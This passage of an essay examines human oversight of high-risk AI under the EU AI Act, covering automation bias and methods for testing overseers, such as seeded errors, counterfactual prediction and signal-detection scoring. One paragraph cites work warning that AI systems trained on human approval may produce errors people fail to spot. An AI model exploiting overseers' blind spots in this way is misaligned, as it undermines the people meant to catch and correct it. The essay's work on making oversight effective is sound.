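Defenders can also point out that most of these experiments test accuracy on cases where the person has the same information as the AI. A real overseer may know something the AI doesn't, such as that an applicant moved her savings last week. Green lists responsiveness to individual circumstances among the reasons for human discretion in government. But experiments on mazes and reviews can't settle whether overseers use such knowledge.

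The most persuasive answer to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. The maze studies and the note about unusual apartments show that people catch more errors when the design helps them. But someone still has to establish whether those conditions exist in each case, which supports much of what Green proposes. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who must prove that oversight works, and when. Green would require the agency to prove it before using the algorithm. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, but it doesn't specify what evidence the provider needs.

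### Awareness without the causes

The AI Act recognises automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one.

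Their main criticism is that the Act calls for awareness of automation bias but neglects its causes. Psychologists link the bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, training, time pressure and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The Act's only explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, even though the deployer controls most of the working conditions. For example, a bank could buy a well-designed system and then give one employee 300 refusals a day to review.

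Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by interpreting Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have competence, training and support. They argue that these should include awareness of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. Their reading is plausible, but the article doesn't mention automation bias.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by telling overseers that automation bias exists. They think this isn't enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The experiments support their concern. Overreliance fell in the maze studies when checking became easier or accuracy paid more, and people corrected the apartment model more when a note pointed out the unusual case. None of these experiments tested a general warning about bias.

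A rule that mentions only the error of deferring too much to a system may also encourage the opposite error. To show that overseers aren't deferring, a provider could design the system to cast doubt on its own outputs, and overseers would then reject more correct outputs. This would harm the deployer and the people affected, such as a creditworthy applicant whose approval an overcautious employee reverses. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted this risk to keep humans in charge of decisions.

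The duty would be hard to enforce because an authority can't observe awareness, and one wrongly accepted output doesn't prove bias. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and recreating the overseer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the records for signs of inattention. For example, if an employee had confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes according to the time stamps, an expert could reasonably doubt that he had read them.

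Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been, and sometimes there is no agreement on this. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%. An overseer who accepts this result has ignored the provider's warning sign, but may still judge the process to have been fair. EU non-discrimination law depends more on context than on such statistics, so a court would struggle to decide whether the overseer deferred to the tool or disagreed with the provider's definition of fairness.

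Article 6(3) exempts certain systems in otherwise high-risk areas from the duty, including some that only support a human assessment, and the provider judges whether the exemption applies. Automation bias can lead people to adopt such a system's output as their decision. Data protection law takes more account of this possibility. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person could decide otherwise. A bank may therefore still be making automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation even if its employee is fully aware of automation bias.

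Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people interact with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect little support for requiring it everywhere because of the cost. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias suggests that its drafters want more than an on-screen warning.

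## How to test whether an overseer interprets outputs correctly

Asking overseers whether they understand a system is easy but reveals little about whether they do. In the experiment described in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI's decisions, predicted its decisions in 20 test cases and rated their own understanding. The explanations were fully correct for one group, 70% correct for a second and 55% correct for a third. The second and third groups predicted the AI's decisions much less accurately than the first, yet 40% and 37% of them said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the first group. Participants' answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with the accuracy of their predictions (0.24 at most).

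The ratings fell somewhat as the explanations got worse, so a bank that surveys many employees might learn that something is wrong. But it couldn't tell which employees misread the output, because ratings tracked accuracy only among people who had correct explanations and already predicted well. Making explanations easier to understand doesn't solve this problem. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which highly comprehensible explanations led to inaccurate interpretations, and cites other work for the argument that simplified explanations can make people overestimate how much they understand.

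### Comprehension questions

A better test is whether the overseer can tell what an output implies. The bank could show its employee the screen for the refused applicant, with the score of 0.38, the threshold of 0.50, the list of reasons and the note about $14,000, and ask whether certain statements follow from it.

| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| With $14,000 in the account and no other change, the system would approve her | Follows |
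| At a threshold of 0.35, the system would approve her | Follows |
| With $20,000 in the account, the system would approve her | Can't tell |
| Her income didn't count against her | Can't tell |

These questions target mistakes people are known to make. *Explanation Navigator* lists several, including treating an explanation of one case as if it described the whole model and inferring more from a heat map than it supports. The test also needs enough statements that do follow, or an employee could pass by always answering "can't tell".

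The answer key has to come from the documentation or from tests on the model, and an explanation card could supply much of it. If the provider has checked that the system approves every balance between $14,000 and $30,000, and the screen shows this, the correct answer about $20,000 changes to "follows".

Comprehension questions come closest to what Article 14(4)(c) requires, but they only measure what an employee can work out when asked. He may answer all four correctly in training and still assume, with 60 files waiting, that $20,000 would have been enough.

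### Predicting the model's output

In a prediction test, the overseer sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts what the system would do if one detail were different. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. The provider gets the correct answers by running the model on the changed cases, so a bank can use the test even though it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the output varies from run to run, as a language model's can, the provider needs to run each changed case several times.

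The choice of cases affects what a score means. Suppose an employee predicts 16 of 20 decisions correctly. If the system approves half of the cases, someone who tosses a coin has only a 0.6% chance of doing that well. If it approves 16 of them, someone who always answers "approve" gets the same score without reading anything. The test should therefore include many changes that reverse the decision, and some that look important but don't reverse it.

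An overseer who predicts a model well may still fail to notice when it is wrong, as happened in the apartment experiments.

### Catching seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among an overseer's cases to see whether they catch it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that airports have long used. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

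The bank has to seed the test with outputs it can be sure are wrong. For example, it can include refusals that the system produced from a mistyped balance, if the bank statement in the file shows the correct balance and rerunning the system with that balance produces an approval.

Suppose an employee reviews 200 cases, 20 with seeded errors and 180 with outputs the bank has verified. He catches 12 of the errors, or 60%, and wrongly rejects 18 of the correct outputs, or 10%. If he had rejected cases at random, the two rates would be about equal, so he can evidently tell wrong outputs from correct ones to some extent.

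Twenty errors are too few to measure his catch rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 39% to 78%. If the bank requires overseers to catch 70% of errors, it can't tell from this result whether he meets the standard. The estimate of his wrong rejections is more precise, with an interval of 6% to 15%, because it is based on 180 cases.

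Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recommend testing whether oversight does better than deferring to the model. The employee fails this test because he makes 174 correct decisions (12 + 162), while accepting every output would have given 180. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious. His review prevents 12 wrong decisions and causes 18, so it is worthwhile if an uncaught error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

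### Comparing decisions with and without the tool

The employee's 60% can't show that the explanation tool on his screen helped him. He may have found all 12 errors by reading the bank statements, and he might have caught more without the tool. To find out, the bank needs a comparison group that reviews the same cases without it, and it should assign employees to the groups at random. Suppose the results for one employee in each group are as follows:

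| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected (of 180) | 18 (10%) | 7 (4%) |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 174 | 181 |

The tool seems to raise the catch rate by 20 percentage points, but the employee who has it also rejects more correct outputs. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from his readiness to give one of the answers. It measures the ability as

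d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. With the tool, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Without it, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.76) = 1.51. The two employees are almost equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and the one with the tool is simply readier to reject. The bank could have achieved much the same by telling its staff to be stricter.

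Even the difference in catch rates could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 10 points in favour of working without the tool to 46 points in favour of using it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 60%, the bank would need nearly 100 seeded errors in each group, or about 1,000 cases at the same rate of seeding. It should also spread the cases over several employees, or it may mistake a difference between two people for an effect of the tool.

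A comparison shows whether a tool changes decisions, but not whether people interpreted it correctly. Adding a condition in which people are asked to look for errors can help explain a poor result. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI-assisted judgement in science, plants one known error and compares a neutral condition with an explicit audit. If the bank's employees catch the errors in the audit but miss them in ordinary work, they can read the output and the problem lies in attention or workload. If they miss the errors in both conditions, the screen or the training is probably inadequate. This distinction matters under Article 14, which requires that overseers be "enabled" to interpret outputs, because the audit condition comes closer to measuring their ability and the neutral condition their usual performance.

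### Why a test with frequent errors overstates vigilance

In the example, one case in ten is wrong. If the real system errs only once in 200 cases, the employee will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than he did in the test. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

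*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The average may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

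If rare errors made the employee with the tool as reluctant to reject as the employee without it, his catch rate would fall from 60% to 40% with almost no change in d′. Among 20,000 real cases with 100 errors, he would catch 40, not the 60 the bank expected from the test.

The size of the drop is uncertain because reviewing loan files differs from searching images. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and the bank's employee seldom gets that feedback. They also describe the opposite effect in sorting tasks without feedback, where people counted more borderline cases as targets when targets became rare. But research on automated systems is consistent with the search experiments. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though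 still fewer than when they did the task manually.

The test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, which the platform revealed after each response. In the remaining images, the share showing cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised that share in the known images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images too, but raised more false alarms.

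Some organisations might welcome this effect and seed errors permanently. Becker and colleagues found that adding known targets to a search task helped students detect more of the real, rare ones, but the benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the real ones. An employee who regularly sees seeded typing errors may get better at spotting those but still miss a score calculated from another customer's file.

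Seeded errors may also be too easy to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems that do research may make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training on human approval leaves the kinds of error that people don't spot. The system's own past errors are therefore better test material than invented ones, although they can include only errors that somebody eventually found.

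A bank could seed errors at the real rate, but it would then need 4,000 cases to include 20 errors. If it instead keeps the rate at 10% permanently, staff always work under the test conditions, so the measured catch rate is more realistic. But staff then have to review about 11% more cases, and the bank must make sure that no seeded decision reaches a customer.

### Proposals for testing compliance

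The AI Act doesn't specify any of these tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist and an observational study. With a checklist, an auditor checks, for example, whether the overseer has received adequate training to understand the system's limitations and whether there is a stop button. In an observational study, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

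Checklists are inexpensive and familiar from product safety, but an organisation can satisfy one without having effective oversight. The employee in the example could have a training certificate, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and still miss eight errors in 20. Langer and colleagues note that a checklist could also grow endlessly, since it might cover the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and much else.

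Empirical tests show whether oversight works, but they need people trained in experimental methods, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after an update or a change of staff. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where it gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be safer to decide whether an empirical test is necessary based on the system's risk.

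They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards. A bank can partly guard against this by writing down, before the test, the pass mark and how many wrong rejections it will allow.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they say successful monitoring requires overseers to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The bank can sort the eight missed errors by which of these conditions failed. If the bank statement wasn't in the file, the information was unavailable. If the employee never opened the statement, he failed to detect it. If he saw the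 different balance and thought it couldn't affect the score, he misinterpreted the output. Only this last kind of error directly concerns Article 14(4)(c).

The framework includes a template for documenting who oversees what, how and with which powers. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Completing the template can expose such flaws before anyone uses the system, but it doesn't measure whether overseers read outputs correctly. The researchers list how to test compliance among the unsolved problems.

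The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias is less than a page long, according to the table of contents published by DIN, so it has little room for a detailed procedure. A test for automation bias would also cover only part of the problem, because an overseer can misread an output without deferring to it.

Searches of research preprints found no published test in which a provider, deployer or regulator checked whether its own overseers interpret outputs correctly. Such tests may exist in company files or on websites that the searches did not cover. Their absence from the preprints is consistent with *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which finds that most work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, and that research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is only beginning.

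### What to do when overseers fail

More training may not be enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports little success from attempts to counter automation bias, including training about the bias, exposure to automation failures and prompts to verify a system's advice. Some people missed errors even after accessing the information that would have revealed them. Paying supervisors to stay attentive also gets more expensive as the AI becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). If a second test after such measures gives the same result, the organisation has to change the task or the system.

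A test can require overseers to check outputs against independent evidence, such as an original bank statement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch AI agents' errors, and that people have to supervise the agents as they work. Checking 200 cases at ten minutes each takes more than 33 hours, which may cancel out the time the system saves.

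A second overseer is another independent check. Suppose two people each catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs, independently of each other. If either can reject an output, together they catch 84% of errors but wrongly reject 19% of correct outputs, and the bank pays for two reviews. The gain shrinks if both tend to miss the same errors. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and a majority vote among seven people missed even more.

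Narrowing the permitted uses has fewer drawbacks if the failures are concentrated in a recognisable group. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI that scores recorded job interviews may underrate applicants when poor sound or an unfamiliar accent causes errors in the transcript. The hiring manager can ignore the score for those applicants and assess them herself. The employer then has to maintain two procedures and keep enough skilled staff for the second. It also needs evidence that the remaining uses are safe, which a small test can't provide. If the 20 seeded errors are split equally among five groups of applicants, an overseer who catches all four in one group may still have a true catch rate of little more than 50% for that group.

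The system can also abstain when it is too uncertain, giving no output and passing the case to a person. Suppose it abstains on 30 of the 200 cases, including 12 of the 20 errors. Staff have to decide those 30 cases, which are likely to be the hardest, without the system's help. The other 170 contain only eight errors, about 5%, all in outputs about which the system was confident. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that rarer errors are harder for people to notice, so the overseer may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

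The provider can also replace the model with a readable one, but it has to pay for redevelopment and measure whether the new model is less accurate. Overseers of the new model need to take the same test, because people can overlook an error even when they can see the model's formula.

If none of this works, the remaining option is not to deploy the system. Much of the loss would then fall on the people it would have helped, such as patients whose deterioration it would have detected earlier. Comparing staff who use the system with staff who work without it can show how large that loss would be. But a high-risk system that people can't effectively oversee doesn't meet Article 14, however accurate it is on average.
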